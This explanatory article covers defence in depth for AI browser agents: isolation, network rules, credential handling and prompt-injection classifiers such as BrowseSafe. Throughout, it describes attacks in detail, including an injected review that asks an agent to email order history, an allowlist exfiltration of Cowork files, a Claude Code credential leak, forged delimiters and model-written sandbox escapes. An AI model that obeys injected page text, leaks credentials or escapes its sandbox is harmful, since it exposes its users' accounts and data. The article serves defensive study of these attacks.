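# Defence in depth for AI-driven browsers on hostile web pages: isolation, input filters and output checks

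## How an AI-driven browser works and what a hostile page can do to it

A browser agent is a language model that operates a web browser. It reads a page, chooses an action such as a click, and repeats until it has done what its user asked. Some agents are part of consumer products. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet are browsers with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome is an extension that adds one to Chrome. Others run unattended on servers, in automated pipelines that fill in forms or collect data.

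All AI-driven browsers share a weakness that ordinary browsers lack. Anyone who can put text on a page that the agent reads can try to give it instructions, and the agent can carry them out. No single protection stops every such attack, so builders combine several, which is called defence in depth. What each protection can do depends on how the agent works.

### The loop

The model operates the browser through ordinary software called the harness, which does the fetching and clicking. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare two pairs of headphones on a shop's website. The harness loads the first product page, converts it into a form the model can process, and adds it to the model's context. The context is the running input that already holds the system's instructions, the user's request and a record of what the agent has seen and done. The model then proposes an action, such as opening the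 page for the second pair. The harness executes it, captures the new state of the page, and the cycle starts again. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe this in *SPIDES* as an observe-then-act loop, which runs until the task is complete or the agent needs something from the user.

The harness is ordinary code, so it can refuse any action the model proposes. The context is more of a problem because it accumulates. Wang, Chen and colleagues point out in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) that whatever the agent reads on one site can stay in its history after it moves to another.

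### What the model sees of a page

Raw HTML, the code of the page, is complete but bulky. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), written by the founder of a company that makes such agents, describes a text box for a weight in kilograms whose markup ran to more than 100 lines. Some harnesses convert the page to Markdown, plain text with light marks for headings and links, which suits reading better than clicking. Others use the accessibility tree, a stripped-down outline that browsers maintain for screen readers. There the same text box takes up two entries, each with a role, a label and a reference number. To fill it in, the model issues a "type" command with the reference number, 39 in this example, and the text. A screenshot is closest to what a person sees, but models often miss small targets in it, such as the 24-pixel day cells of a calendar. The accessibility tree also has gaps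 where site builders left buttons unlabelled, so Vardanyan combines the tree with screenshots.

The choice also determines which attacks can reach the model. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven products in January and February 2026. All seven read text outside the visible part of the page, but only ChatGPT Atlas and Claude for Chrome also read elements that the page hides from view altogether. A user looking at the same screen may therefore not know what the agent has read. The tests recorded what each agent did, which is weak evidence about what it could do.

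### Whose accounts the agent holds

In a consumer browser, the agent is usually logged in to the same sites as its user. Websites recognise a returning user by cookies, small tokens that the browser stores and sends back with each request. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), a security firm's account of attacks it carried out itself, reports that current agentic browsers automatically attach those cookies to the agent's requests. A bank or webmail provider therefore treats the agent's requests as the user's own.

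A pipeline on a server typically starts with an empty browser and no accounts, so an attacker who takes control of it has no inbox to read. Trail of Bits recommends much the same setup for consumer products, but concedes that it removes much of their appeal. An attacker can still do harm through the server, because the operator may have given the agent credentials for the job, the machine may be able to reach internal systems that outsiders cannot, and often nobody is available to approve an irreversible action before it happens.

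### Prompt injection

The user who wants headphones is logged in to the shop and to webmail in the same browser. In a review on one of the product pages, a stranger writes a few words about the bass, then instructs any assistant comparing headphones to open the customer's order history and email it to an address the stranger controls. The shop is honest, and the user hasn't asked for anything involving old orders or email, but the agent has access to both the order history and the mailbox through the user's logins.

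The review is an attempt at prompt injection, in which a model treats text or images in a page as instructions, against its user's wishes. It can work because the model receives the user's request and the stranger's review as text in the same context. Models do ignore many injected instructions, so Trail of Bits overstates the problem a little when it says that language models cannot distinguish data from instructions. But nobody has shown a model that ignores all of them, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that OpenAI has acknowledged that perfect protection inside the model is impossible.

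### Origins, and what browsers already do about hostile pages

Browsers have coped with hostile pages for decades, mainly by keeping sites apart. They separate pages by origin, which *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), an internet standard, defines as the combination of scheme, host and port in a web address. Pages whose addresses differ only in path share an origin, but changing http to https, dropping the "www" or moving from port 80 to port 8080 gives a different origin.

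The same-origin policy limits how code from one origin can use data from another. In Wang and colleagues' formulation of the central check, a script running on page $w_k$ may read data belonging to page $w_s$ only if $o(w_k) = o(w_s)$, where $o(w)$ is the origin of page $w$. According to W3C's *Same Origin Policy*, the policy is meant to let people visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering in their sessions with honest ones. If a user has a bank open in one tab and a scammer's page in the next, the scammer's scripts cannot read the bank balance.

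The policy has important limits for agents. Barth explains that browsers generally forbid a page to read data from another origin but let it send data there, because otherwise links would not work. Browsers also do not isolate content within an origin. The stranger's review and the user's order history both belong to the shop's origin, so the policy does not separate them.

In an ordinary browser this does no harm, because the review is only text. In the 2011 standard, Barth distinguishes content that carries its origin's authority, such as a script, from passive content that carries none, such as an image. Sites that accept public posts take care to keep them passive. If they fail, a stranger's post can run as code with the site's authority, an attack known as cross-site scripting. Barth also warns against adding new web features that give authority to content that sites had assumed was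 inert, as a browser agent does when it obeys a review.

### How an agent carries data across the line

The same-origin policy restricts scripts, not users. A user may copy an account number from one tab and paste it into another, and the browser allows this because the user is presumed to have intended it. The policy doesn't stop an agent from doing the same, because the agent reads pages and types into boxes as a user would, and no script crosses an origin. Text injected into a page can therefore prompt the agent to copy data between origins, which makes that text, as Wang and colleagues put it, a kind of script for the agent.

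Their benchmark, SOPBench, measures how often this happens. The agent first does a harmless task on a synthetic page that contains private data, such as a mailbox, bank or pharmacy page. It then moves to a second page from a different origin, where injected text asks for that data. A run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the targeted data into the second page. The open-source browser BrowserOS, running GPT-5.4, did this in 3 to 42% of runs, depending on the kind of data, when the second page imitated Reddit and the attacker had only posted on it. When the second page was an online form owned by the attacker, the range was 81 to 100%. Full control of the page probably helps the attacker, but the agent may also enter data more readily because forms are meant to be filled in. The test does not separate the two explanations.

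Data also crossed between origins with no attacker present. The researchers used an iframe (a window in a page that displays a second page) to embed a page from one origin in a page from another. The user then asked for a summary of everything, written into a text box on the outer page. BrowserOS copied the framed data into the outer page in every run, with all three models tested. This is arguably what the user asked for, since the request covered the whole page. When the agent visited the two pages one after the other without injected text, the researchers saw no violations.

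Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that where an agent can both read across origins and act, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's defences against prompt injection. Of the products they tested, Atlas in its Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet read frames from other origins. Brave, Edge, Firefox and Atlas without Agent Mode did not, although Edge's assistant freely read other tabs. Vendors may have changed any of this since.

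Zverev and colleagues argue that holding the agent to the same-origin policy as well would be neither necessary nor sufficient. People want agents to cross origins, for instance to gather laptop specifications from several retailers into a note-taking app. An agent can also leak data without crossing origins, for example by posting the user's account details as a public comment on the same site. Their proposal instead uses labels on the individual elements of a page.

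### Where an attacker can stand

An attacker who owns a whole site controls everything on it, including its scripts, its layout and forms that submit themselves, but has to get the agent to visit. An attacker who posts on a legitimate site, like the stranger with the review, controls much less, often a few lines of text in a fixed place. However, the agent visits that site without being lured there, and it is already logged in.

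The attacker's remaining position is a third-party frame on an honest page, typically an advertisement. The same-origin policy stops the frame's scripts from reading the page around it, but an agent that reads both the frame and the page has their contents in one context. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe how a hostile advertisement can attack the page that hosts it. They also describe the reverse, where a hostile page embeds a frame from a sensitive site and attacks that frame, provided the sensitive site allows other sites to frame it and its cookies still work inside the frame.

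A list of trusted websites therefore helps mainly against attackers who own sites. The other two kinds of attacker place their instructions on pages that the user is right to trust. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), written for Google's browser security team, names all three as sources of injected instructions.

### What the attack is aimed at

Some attacks target the browser software rather than the model. A malicious page exploits a memory bug in the renderer, the process that draws the page, and runs the attacker's code there. *Site Isolation is Dead* (Lee, Keum and colleagues) counted 295 published vulnerabilities in Chrome between January 2023 and December 2025, with about six memory-corruption bugs a month. On average, at least one every two months let an attacker run code inside a renderer. Agentic browsers may be more vulnerable than Chrome.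 Trail of Bits found that many of them ran on versions of Chromium, the open-source code beneath Chrome, that were weeks or months behind on security patches.

Other attacks target the model, and some succeed just by changing its answer. Trail of Bits got an agent to recommend a company that does not exist. A review that tilts the headphone comparison toward one brand would be the same kind of attack. It would be hard to catch because the agent does nothing except give its user a bad answer.

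More often, attackers use the model to reach the user's accounts and data. Zverev and colleagues distinguish attacks on confidentiality, which send private data to someone not entitled to it (exfiltration), from attacks on integrity, which take consequential actions in the user's name, such as buying an item with a saved card. The headphone review is an attempted attack on confidentiality, though it also involves sending an email the user never wrote.

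If the harness requires the user's approval before sending an email, the attacker needs the user to approve it. Trail of Bits expects users to accept long previews blindly. An attacker can make approval more likely, because an agent influenced by injected text may also write the explanation that the user reads. In one of the firm's demonstrations, the hostile document included a harmless description of itself for the agent to show to anyone who asked for a summary.

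### Layers

Computer security took the idea of defence in depth from fortification. In a February 2000 brochure, the US military's Joint Staff compared a computer network's safeguards to a castle's successive walls and ditches, and warned that using the same method at every barrier might not stop a variety of attacks.

A layer is one protection that can stop an attack, or limit its harm, after another has failed. Preventive layers are meant to keep the injected text from reaching the model, or the model from acting on it. Containment layers restrict what the model can reach or do, on the assumption that it will sometimes obey an attacker. For example, an agent with no access to webmail cannot send the email even if it obeys the injected text in the review.

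Layers can also be deterministic or probabilistic. A deterministic layer applies a fixed rule. Parker describes one in Chrome, which asks for confirmation before its agent opens any site on a list of sensitive ones. A probabilistic layer makes a judgment that is sometimes wrong. Examples are Chrome's classifier for injected text and training a model to disregard such text. Zverev and colleagues observe that most defences in use are probabilistic, and that attackers who adapt to them have repeatedly bypassed them. A deterministic layer has no error rate for an attacker to exploit, but its rule may allow harmful actions. For example, a rule that allows access to the user's webmail also allows any message to be sent from it.

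## Isolation: limiting what the browser and the agent can reach

Isolation limits what the browser and the agent can reach, whatever they try to do. Builders nest several boundaries. The browser confines each page, a container or virtual machine confines the browser, and network rules limit what that container or machine can connect to. The most valuable credentials stay outside all of these boundaries.

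Engineers built the inner boundaries before browser agents existed, to defend against pages that exploit a bug and run the attacker's code. These boundaries do almost nothing against injected text, because an agent that follows instructions in a stranger's review is using the browser normally. The outer boundaries can limit the harm from both kinds of attack.

### The renderer sandbox and site isolation

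Chrome's renderer sandbox uses the operating system to deny renderers direct access to files and other programs. A renderer that needs a cookie or a stored password must request it by message from the browser process, the privileged part of Chrome. Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* assumes that an attacker has already taken over a renderer and can run any code there. Such an attacker can forge messages to the browser process, so isolation depends on how well the browser process checks the messages it receives.

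Chrome's site isolation puts pages from different sites in different renderers and locks each renderer to its site. According to Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation*, the browser process can then refuse a renderer's requests for any other site's data. A site is broader than an origin because it consists only of the scheme and the registered domain, so mail.example.com and shop.example.com belong to the same site. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, Chrome has isolated all sites on desktop computers since version 67. On Android, it isolates only the sites that users log in to.

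An attacker who compromises a renderer therefore gets access to only one site's data, usually the attacker's own. The cookies, passwords, stored data and frame text of other sites stay out of reach. Chromium lists some gaps in this protection; for example, a compromised renderer can read images and generic binary files from other sites unless their servers forbid it. To get much further, the attacker needs another bug that lets code escape the sandbox. That bug would give the attacker control of the browser process, and with it access to every account in the browser and any files the browser's user can read.

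None of this restrains the agent. Neither site isolation nor the same-origin policy limits it, because the harness collects content from all the renderers. The agent can follow the instructions in the headphone review even if no renderer has been compromised.

### Settings that undo the browser's protection

Automated pipelines often switch the renderer sandbox off. Chromium's sandbox does not work when the browser runs as root, the Linux user with full privileges, and many containers run everything as root, including the standard image for Playwright, a widely used browser automation library. Playwright's *Docker* documentation page recommends against using that image for untrusted websites. It advises people who crawl such sites to create an ordinary user and load a seccomp profile, which lists the system calls a program may make.

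Many operators disable the browser's sandbox with a launch flag. *Three ways you can run Playwright in Docker*, by Browserless, a vendor of hosted browsers, describes this as the common fix, acceptable only to someone who fully trusts every page. Sometimes the operator doesn't choose it. In an online discussion from May 2024 or earlier, *Start browser with sandbox enabled*, a maintainer of one automation image conceded that the image always launches Chrome with the sandbox off. Browser agents open pages that nobody has vetted, so disabling the sandbox is nearly always a mistake for them.

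The cost of an attack depends on how many bugs the attacker has to find. According to *I let Claude Opus to write me a Chrome exploit*, the security firm Hacktron's account of its own experiment, a full attack on a desktop app built on Chromium takes three bugs with the sandbox on and two with it off.

Puppeteer Guide's *Always run Chrome/Chromium with the sandbox* argues that people also disable site isolation too casually. This is a less serious mistake, because it does not by itself let a page run commands on the machine. It matters most when the browser is logged in to a site, because a hostile page may then share a process with that site.

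An exposed debugging port lets an attacker take over the browser without exploiting a bug. Harnesses commonly control Chromium through the interface that its developer tools (DevTools) use. The Chromium project warns that an attacker who controlled the DevTools window could read the cookies and storage of every origin in the page and run scripts in any of its frames. Chrome trusts that window and does not defend against it. The same interface can listen on a network port, and if that port accepts connections from outside the harness, a neighbouring container can take over the browser just by connecting. Builders can avoid this by connecting the harness to the browser through a pipe, which has no network address.

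### Outdated builds and AI-found vulnerabilities

From January to early November 2026, Google fixed eight Chrome flaws that attackers had already exploited (Kovacs, 2026, *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year*). The latest was a memory bug that a specially crafted page could potentially trigger. IBTimes Australia (2026) reported the same number for all of 2025 in *Google Patches Eighth Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026*.

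Google's security team now uses language models to search Chrome's code for bugs, and it is finding far more of them. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports 1,072 security fixes in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 major versions combined. One bug the team found this way had been in the code for over 13 years. It let a compromised renderer trick the browser process into reading local files, which the sandbox is meant to prevent.

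Known exploitation of browser bugs has not risen in step with their discovery, though undetected attacks are not counted. Google argues that each fix removes a foothold for attackers, but a fix protects only the browsers that install it. Publishing it puts the others at greater risk, because Chromium's source code is public and attackers can study the fix to find and exploit the bug. Fixes have typically taken weeks to reach most users. Google is moving to major versions every two weeks with weekly security updates, and is testing two security releases a week, but an update still takes effect only when the browser restarts.

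Browsers on servers are hard to keep patched. Operators pin the browser to one version so that their scripts keep working, and Playwright recommends pinning its image too, so someone has to schedule an image rebuild for each upgrade. One Chromium update for ALT Linux in August 2026, *ALT-PU-2026-12726-1* (2026), fixed 411 known issues, including a critical flaw that could let an attacker who had compromised the renderer escape its sandbox. A pipeline that skipped the update kept running with those publicly listed issues unpatched. Consumer software also lags, including the agentic browsers that Trail of Bits examined and Discord's desktop app, which Hacktron found nine major versions behind.

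Language models are also getting better at turning bugs into attacks. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, wrote a browser exploit that worked only in a test environment with some protections removed, and Anthropic noted that the model could not yet escape the sandbox. Anthropic reported that in one case Claude Mythos Preview, the model's successor in these tests, chained four vulnerabilities to escape both the renderer sandbox and the operating system's sandbox.

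Mythos Preview produced working exploits in 72.4% of trials against Firefox's JavaScript engine, but Alderson, in *Has Mythos just broken the deal that kept the internet safe*, cautions that the engine ran without the rest of the browser around it. Still, the renderer sandbox has always relied partly on the effort needed to find several bugs and make them work together. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, were most concerned by the ability to combine steps into complete attack chains. As the effort needed falls, builders have more reason to assume that the browser will sometimes be compromised and to put another boundary around it.

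### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

A container gives a group of processes its own view of files and the network. It stops an attacker who has escaped from the browser but has no way to attack the operating system. Its weakness is that all containers on a machine share the kernel, the core of the operating system. A single kernel vulnerability is enough to escape, according to *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on clusters of servers. The attacker then controls the host and every other container on it.

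gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, keeps programs in a container away from the host's kernel. When a program makes a system call, such as a request to open a file, a component called the Sentry intercepts it and carries it out with its own code. The Sentry itself may make only a restricted set of calls to the host. As gVisor's *Security Model* explains, the Sentry's separate code is unlikely to contain the same bugs as the kernel it replaces. An attacker thus needs a flaw in the Sentry and then another in what little of the host it can touch.

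gVisor's design follows a Google rule, described in gVisor's *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (2020), that a system should have two layers of protection that take different compromises to break. If containers share a sandbox and the Sentry, gVisor's user-space kernel, is compromised, the attacker can reach the other containers in that sandbox but not yet the host. Programs that make many system calls run more slowly under gVisor.

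A virtual machine isolates the browser further by giving it its own kernel on simulated hardware. An attacker who gains root inside the virtual machine controls everything in it, but must still break the hypervisor, the software that runs it, to reach the host. An attacker who does so controls the host and all its other virtual machines. Starting a virtual machine for every task is now practical because Firecracker, a stripped-down hypervisor, boots one in a few hundred milliseconds at most. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a system for running agents, uses Firecracker to give every job its own virtual machine.

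gVisor's developers dispute that virtual machines are automatically safer than their product. They have an interest in the answer, but they are right that simulated devices can be more complex than the system calls they replace, and can have bugs of their own. gVisor offers little protection against attacks on the hardware itself, and virtual machines do not rule them out either. The choice probably matters less than having either one in place of a plain container.

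### Profiles, files and downloads

An attacker who compromises the browser can reach everything inside the isolation boundary, so builders should keep little there and delete it often. A browser stores its cookies, history and cached data in a folder called a profile. If each task starts with a fresh profile, an attacker finds no old logins, and nothing planted during one task remains for the next. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends a new sandbox for each session, because a persistent one can carry contamination from one user to another.

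Deleting the browser profile does not clear the agent's memory if the harness stores it elsewhere. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) warns that an injection that gets into such memory loads again every time the agent starts.

That account is the most detailed public record of how agent isolation has worked and failed in practice, but none of the three products it covers is a browser. The chat service claude.ai runs code in gVisor containers on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code is a programming agent on the user's computer, and Claude Cowork is an agent for office work that runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Browser agents face the same problems with files, network access and credentials. The products' network rules are less suited to a consumer browser, which can't do its job if it is limited to a few approved destinations, as a programming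 agent can.

Downloads move hostile content from the renderer to disk. Another program may then open the file and run whatever it contains, or the agent may read it and find more instructions. According to *Mind the Web* (2025), a study of web agent security, agents that run locally with a clean browser usually have the same access to files as any other program. A clean browser therefore does not stop them from reaching files already on the disk. A pipeline can keep downloads inside the virtual machine and pass out only the file that the task was meant to produce.

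Consumer products need access to some real files. Claude Cowork gives its virtual machine access only to a workspace folder that the user picks and a settings folder. It can open folders as read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. Anthropic points out that a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location, can lead out of the shared folder, so software must find where the link leads before checking whether the path is allowed.

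### Network rules

Data can leak from a virtual machine with an open network connection even if the attacker's code can never escape it. That code may also be able to reach other systems worth attacking. gVisor's documentation notes that an attacker doesn't need to escape a container if there is already an exploitable service on the network.

For a pipeline, the obvious targets are internal systems, such as an administration page that has no password because outsiders cannot reach it. In the cloud, another target is the metadata service, an internal address where a machine can look up its own settings and often its own temporary credentials. If injected text gets the agent to open such an address, the request comes from inside the network, and nothing marks it as one that the layers nearer the browser should block. In 2026 misconfigured test environments let AI agents reach the systems of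 real organisations during evaluations of Anthropic's models, as the company disclosed that July.

The remedy is to block private and metadata addresses outside the browser, where a compromised browser cannot change the rule. The rule has to apply to the IP address the machine connects to, because an attacker can register an innocent-looking name that points to an internal address, or redirect the browser there from a public page.

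Egress control also covers traffic to the outside, usually through an allowlist of domains that the agent may contact. Vardanyan recommends a strict allowlist, so that an agent that moves customer records into Salesforce can contact only the customer database and Salesforce. He claims that this prevents the agent from sending data to third-party servers, whatever instructions it encounters. He is right about servers that are not on the list, but data can still leave through the allowed ones.

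This happened to Claude Cowork, whose allowlist included Anthropic's own programming interface, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's workspace could carry hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account. The proxy, a program that relays and checks network traffic, allowed the upload because its destination was on the allowlist.

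Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as a "capability grant" than as a filter on destinations. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so a filter that does not decrypt it can read little more than the server's name and must allow or block the whole connection. If it allows the connection, the agent can use every function at that address, including uploads, public posts and messages to strangers, and can do so with anyone's account. Vardanyan's example of a safely specialised agent is a researcher confined to LinkedIn and public search, but without further restrictions that agent could send a LinkedIn message to an attacker.

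Finer rules require a proxy that decrypts and reads the requests. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a sandbox for agents' code, compares common isolation tools, including containers, small virtual machines and gVisor, and finds that none of them natively offers rules by type of request and path within a site. Even such rules would not have stopped the Cowork upload if uploads were part of normal use. Anthropic fixed the problem by checking whose account the request was for. A new proxy inside the virtual machine passes only requests that carry that machine's own session token. Anthropic put the proxy there because a request's origin can be identified only inside the virtual machine. On the company's servers, the attacker's upload looked like any customer's. However, code that gains root inside the machine may be able to tamper with the proxy.

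### Keeping credentials out of reach

The surest way to keep a password or access key from leaking is to keep it off the agent's virtual machine. *Tracekit Box* keeps the real key outside the virtual machine and gives the agent a meaningless placeholder. When a request goes to the exact host the key is for, a proxy outside the machine swaps the placeholder for the real key in one designated header. In traffic it can read, the proxy blocks the key and the placeholder everywhere else, and deletes the key from replies in case a server sends it back.

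When a proxy attaches the key to a machine's requests, an attacker who takes over the machine cannot steal the key and use it later, but can still send requests through the proxy for as long as the machine runs. Claude Cowork limits this misuse differently. It keeps the user's credentials in the computer's own credential store and gives the virtual machine a token with fewer rights, which the company can revoke without affecting the user's login.

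The technique suits access keys better than website logins. Sites issue cookies to the browser and change them during a session, so a consumer browser that works with the user's accounts has to hold the real cookies. For logins, the closest substitute is an account with few rights, created for the task. The operator of a pipeline can set up such an account, but few consumers will.

An agent that can read credentials can be tricked into leaking them. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine set-up instructions. One step was to read the file that holds the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs.

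These were 25 repeats of one prompt, so they don't measure how often attacks succeed in general. No other layer was likely to help, because the model's defences look for instructions that conflict with what the user wants, and here the user had typed the malicious instructions. Anthropic holds that only isolation could have stopped the attack, either by blocking the outgoing request or by keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach. In a browser, most injected text arrives through pages, which gives filters and the model more evidence of an attack. But a user can just as easily paste a stranger's prompt into a browser agent, and then the same reasoning applies.

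### Self-built parts and blind spots

Anthropic concludes from its incidents that the weakest part of a system is usually the one its builders wrote themselves. The hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor held up in all its products, but the allowlist proxy it had built itself failed.

Claude Code is better evidence for this than the proxy, which correctly enforced a rule that was too broad. The hypervisor did not have to judge whether an upload was legitimate, so it could not fail in the same way. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in which Claude Code processed material from a project folder before asking whether the user trusted the folder. In the clearest case, an attacker's settings file ran a command as soon as a programmer opened the project, and a sandbox or permission prompt cannot stop anything that runs before it.

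In a browser agent, the harness, the proxy and the link to the debugging interface are usually the builder's own work, and fewer people have attacked them than have attacked Chromium or Linux. Builders who follow Anthropic's advice will use established sandboxes where they exist and spend their review time on the custom code that remains.

Isolation also makes it harder for defenders to notice attacks. Companies run monitoring software on employees' computers to detect break-ins, but this software cannot monitor what happens inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine. Corporate security teams asked Anthropic why. The company now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it admits is not the same as watching live. A browser in a virtual machine has the same problem. Unless its builder exports a record of pages opened and requests sent, defenders may miss an attack that stays inside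 the virtual machine or one that leaves through a permitted site.

### Wanted and unwanted requests to the same site

The injected review in the headphones example can still succeed with every protection in this section in place. Even if the browser is up to date and runs in its own virtual machine, internal addresses are blocked, and the network rules allow only the shop and the webmail provider, the user is logged in to both sites. The agent can therefore read the review at the shop and send the email from the user's webmail account.

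Manual approval of each step becomes less useful as people stop reading closely what they approve. An alternative is to write rules based on what the agent's requests do. *ceLLMate* (2025) describes a sandbox built on Chrome that intercepts the agent's web requests and matches them against an "agent sitemap", which maps a site's raw requests to the actions they carry out. A policy can then allow the agent to read orders but forbid it to send mail, regardless of why the model tries to send it. The paper reports that this blocks entire classes of prompt injection with negligible delay.

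Such a policy would work for the headphone task, since comparing headphones involves no email. But someone has to choose the right policy for each task. *ceLLMate* tests language models for that job and finds them highly accurate, but if a model picks too permissive a policy, the fixed rules will let the agent use the extra permissions.

Isolation is harder when the task needs the dangerous action. If the user asks the agent to answer a hotel's email about a booking, the policy must allow the agent to send email. Injected text in the hotel's message might get the agent to add the user's passport number to the reply. That reply would go to the expected address, from the right account, through the same type of request as a legitimate reply. Only its content would be wrong, and a boundary around the browser cannot judge content.

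## Input filters: removing or flagging attacks before the model acts on them

Isolation does not distinguish hostile reviews from honest ones, so builders also filter what the model reads. Some filters sanitise the page by removing parts such as hidden text, comments and unrelated frames. Others leave the page intact and mark its text as untrusted. A classifier predicts whether the page contains an attack, and the harness determines how to handle flagged pages.

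Every kind of filter has trouble with legitimate pages, because they are full of instructions too. Online shops tell visitors to enter a code or tick a box, and an agent that ignored all such instructions could not buy anything. Even phrases typical of prompt injection are poor evidence of an attack. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 such phrases and checked the 27,860 matches, of which only 12,075 were real injections. The false matches were usually tutorials, documentation, code samples and news articles about prompt injection.

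### Sanitising

The same survey gives good reason to sanitise, because users could not see about 87% of the injections it confirmed. About 70% were in places a browser never displays, such as response headers, comments and metadata. An agent that reads only the accessibility tree or a screenshot never receives most of those. Other injections were hidden by styling, with text in nearly the background colour, behind another element, outside the visible area or too small to read.

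To find styled text of this kind, a sanitiser must render the page and apply some definition of "hidden". Khodayari and colleagues counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that accessibility guidelines recommend for ordinary text. Many legitimate sites use text with lower contrast than that. Legitimate pages also contain hidden text for screen readers and hidden form fields that carry security tokens, as Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) point out in *BrowseSafe*. Menus stay hidden until someone opens them. A sanitiser that removes everything hidden will therefore break some ordinary tasks, but a more lenient one can miss attacks.

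Converting a page to plain text can make injections more likely to succeed if the conversion keeps hidden words. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages containing 100 different injections, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs on plain text, against 1.1% on HTML and 1.1% on an outline of the rendered page. The plain-text version kept hidden words but stripped the markup that indicated they were hidden. The HTML figure understates the risk a little, because about 20% of the HTML runs failed outright, mostly on pages too long for the model. The outline is a fairer comparison, since only 3.5% of its runs failed.

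Frames are easier to remove than hidden text, because each has an origin that the harness can check. In the design Parker describes for Chrome, the model never receives a frame whose origin is unrelated to the task. A gating function that is not exposed to page content decides which origins are related. This should keep out most hostile advertisements. But shops often put the payment form in a frame from another company, and wrongly excluding that frame can leave the agent unable to complete the checkout. Chrome's first version was simpler and tracked only the origins on which the agent may act.

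None of this stops the headphone review, which is visible and on the shop's own page. The harness could drop all reviews, but a user comparing headphones may well want them.

### Marking

Marking keeps untrusted text, such as a review, and warns the model about it. In the simplest form, the harness puts a delimiter at each end of the page text and tells the model that everything in between is data. Some versions alter the text, for instance by putting a rare character between words, so that the model can tell throughout that it came from the page. Parker reports that Chrome uses one such technique, called spotlighting, to make the model strongly prefer the user's instructions to the page's.

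An attacker can forge a delimiter. In one type of attack in Zhang and colleagues' test set, the attacker writes a line announcing the end of the context, followed by a new instruction. A harness can make forgery much harder by choosing a random delimiter for each page.

The main advantage of marking is that it removes nothing from legitimate pages. However, the model can still obey marked text. Marking also doesn't distinguish the shop's request to enter a delivery address from the stranger's request for the order history. How much marking helps depends almost entirely on the model.

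### BrowseSafe: a classifier and the system around it

Zhang and colleagues at Perplexity and Purdue University published BrowseSafe in November 2025. It consists of a classifier, a design for using it and a benchmark of 14,719 pages. The researchers took the page structures from the traffic of a browser agent with millions of users but generated the attacks.

In their design, developers first flag every tool that might return content written by outsiders, including tools that read web pages, emails, calendar entries and uploaded files. Any call to a flagged tool triggers a scan. The system removes summaries and notes that a model has added and scans only the raw content. Otherwise an attacker could place an instruction where a summariser tends to skip it, and the classifier would never receive it.

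The system splits long pages into chunks and classifies them in parallel to save time. If the classifier flags any chunk, the system treats the whole page as hostile, so false alarms are more likely on long pages. If each clean chunk has an independent chance $p$ of a false alarm, a clean page of $n$ chunks has a chance of $1-(1-p)^n$, which is about 2% when $p$ is 0.1% and $n$ is 20. Because the chunks do not overlap, an attacker may also evade the classifier by splitting an instruction between them. Zhang and colleagues leave attacks spread across a page to future work.

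When the system blocks a page, it replaces the tool's output with a placeholder that explains the block. Otherwise, the agent might treat the missing output as a technical fault and try again. The placeholder omits the details of the attack, partly so that the agent cannot be misled by the attack while describing it to the user.

The classifier caught 84% of attacks at a threshold that gives false alarms on 1% of clean pages, and it took less than a second per page. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored somewhat lower and took 23 seconds or more. Training on the right data probably explains much of the gap in scores, and the researchers concede that most of the models they tested would do as well or better with the same training.

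The training data had to include harmless look-alikes, such as legitimate hidden fields, because detectors trained without them memorised the vocabulary of attacks. Look-alikes also made the other models less accurate. Zhang and colleagues found that balanced accuracy (the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of clean pages passed) fell across more than 20 models, from about 90% on pages with no look-alikes to about 81% on pages with three.

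Models also detected hidden attacks more easily than visible ones. Their average balanced accuracy was about 92% for instructions in hidden data attributes and about 75% for instructions written into ordinary paragraphs. Sanitising does not remove visible text, where classifiers are weakest. BrowseSafe's classifier generalised well to new websites, but its score dropped sharply on attack placements left out of its training data.

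### BrowseSafe++: real injections and paired pages

An obvious objection to BrowseSafe is that its attacks were artificial. In October 2026 a largely overlapping team addressed this in *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) with a new benchmark of 38,675 pairs of pages. Of these, 32,187 were built around injections that Perplexity's agent had encountered on live websites, and the rest came from BrowseSafe.

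The researchers started from pages that the agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. A classifier had flagged about 603,000 of them, and the researchers added a daily sample of pages that matched suspicious phrases. Removing duplicates left about 1.09 million candidates. Three language models then judged each page twice, and the researchers kept a page if at least four of the six votes were for an injection. This left 58,036 pages, or 5.3% of the candidates.

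To protect privacy, another model rewrote each surviving page with fictional names and brands but left the injection's wording unchanged. The researchers then produced versions of each page with and without the injection, and converted both into HTML, Markdown, an accessibility tree and a screenshot. Later checks removed more pages, including pairs whose injection did not appear in all four views.

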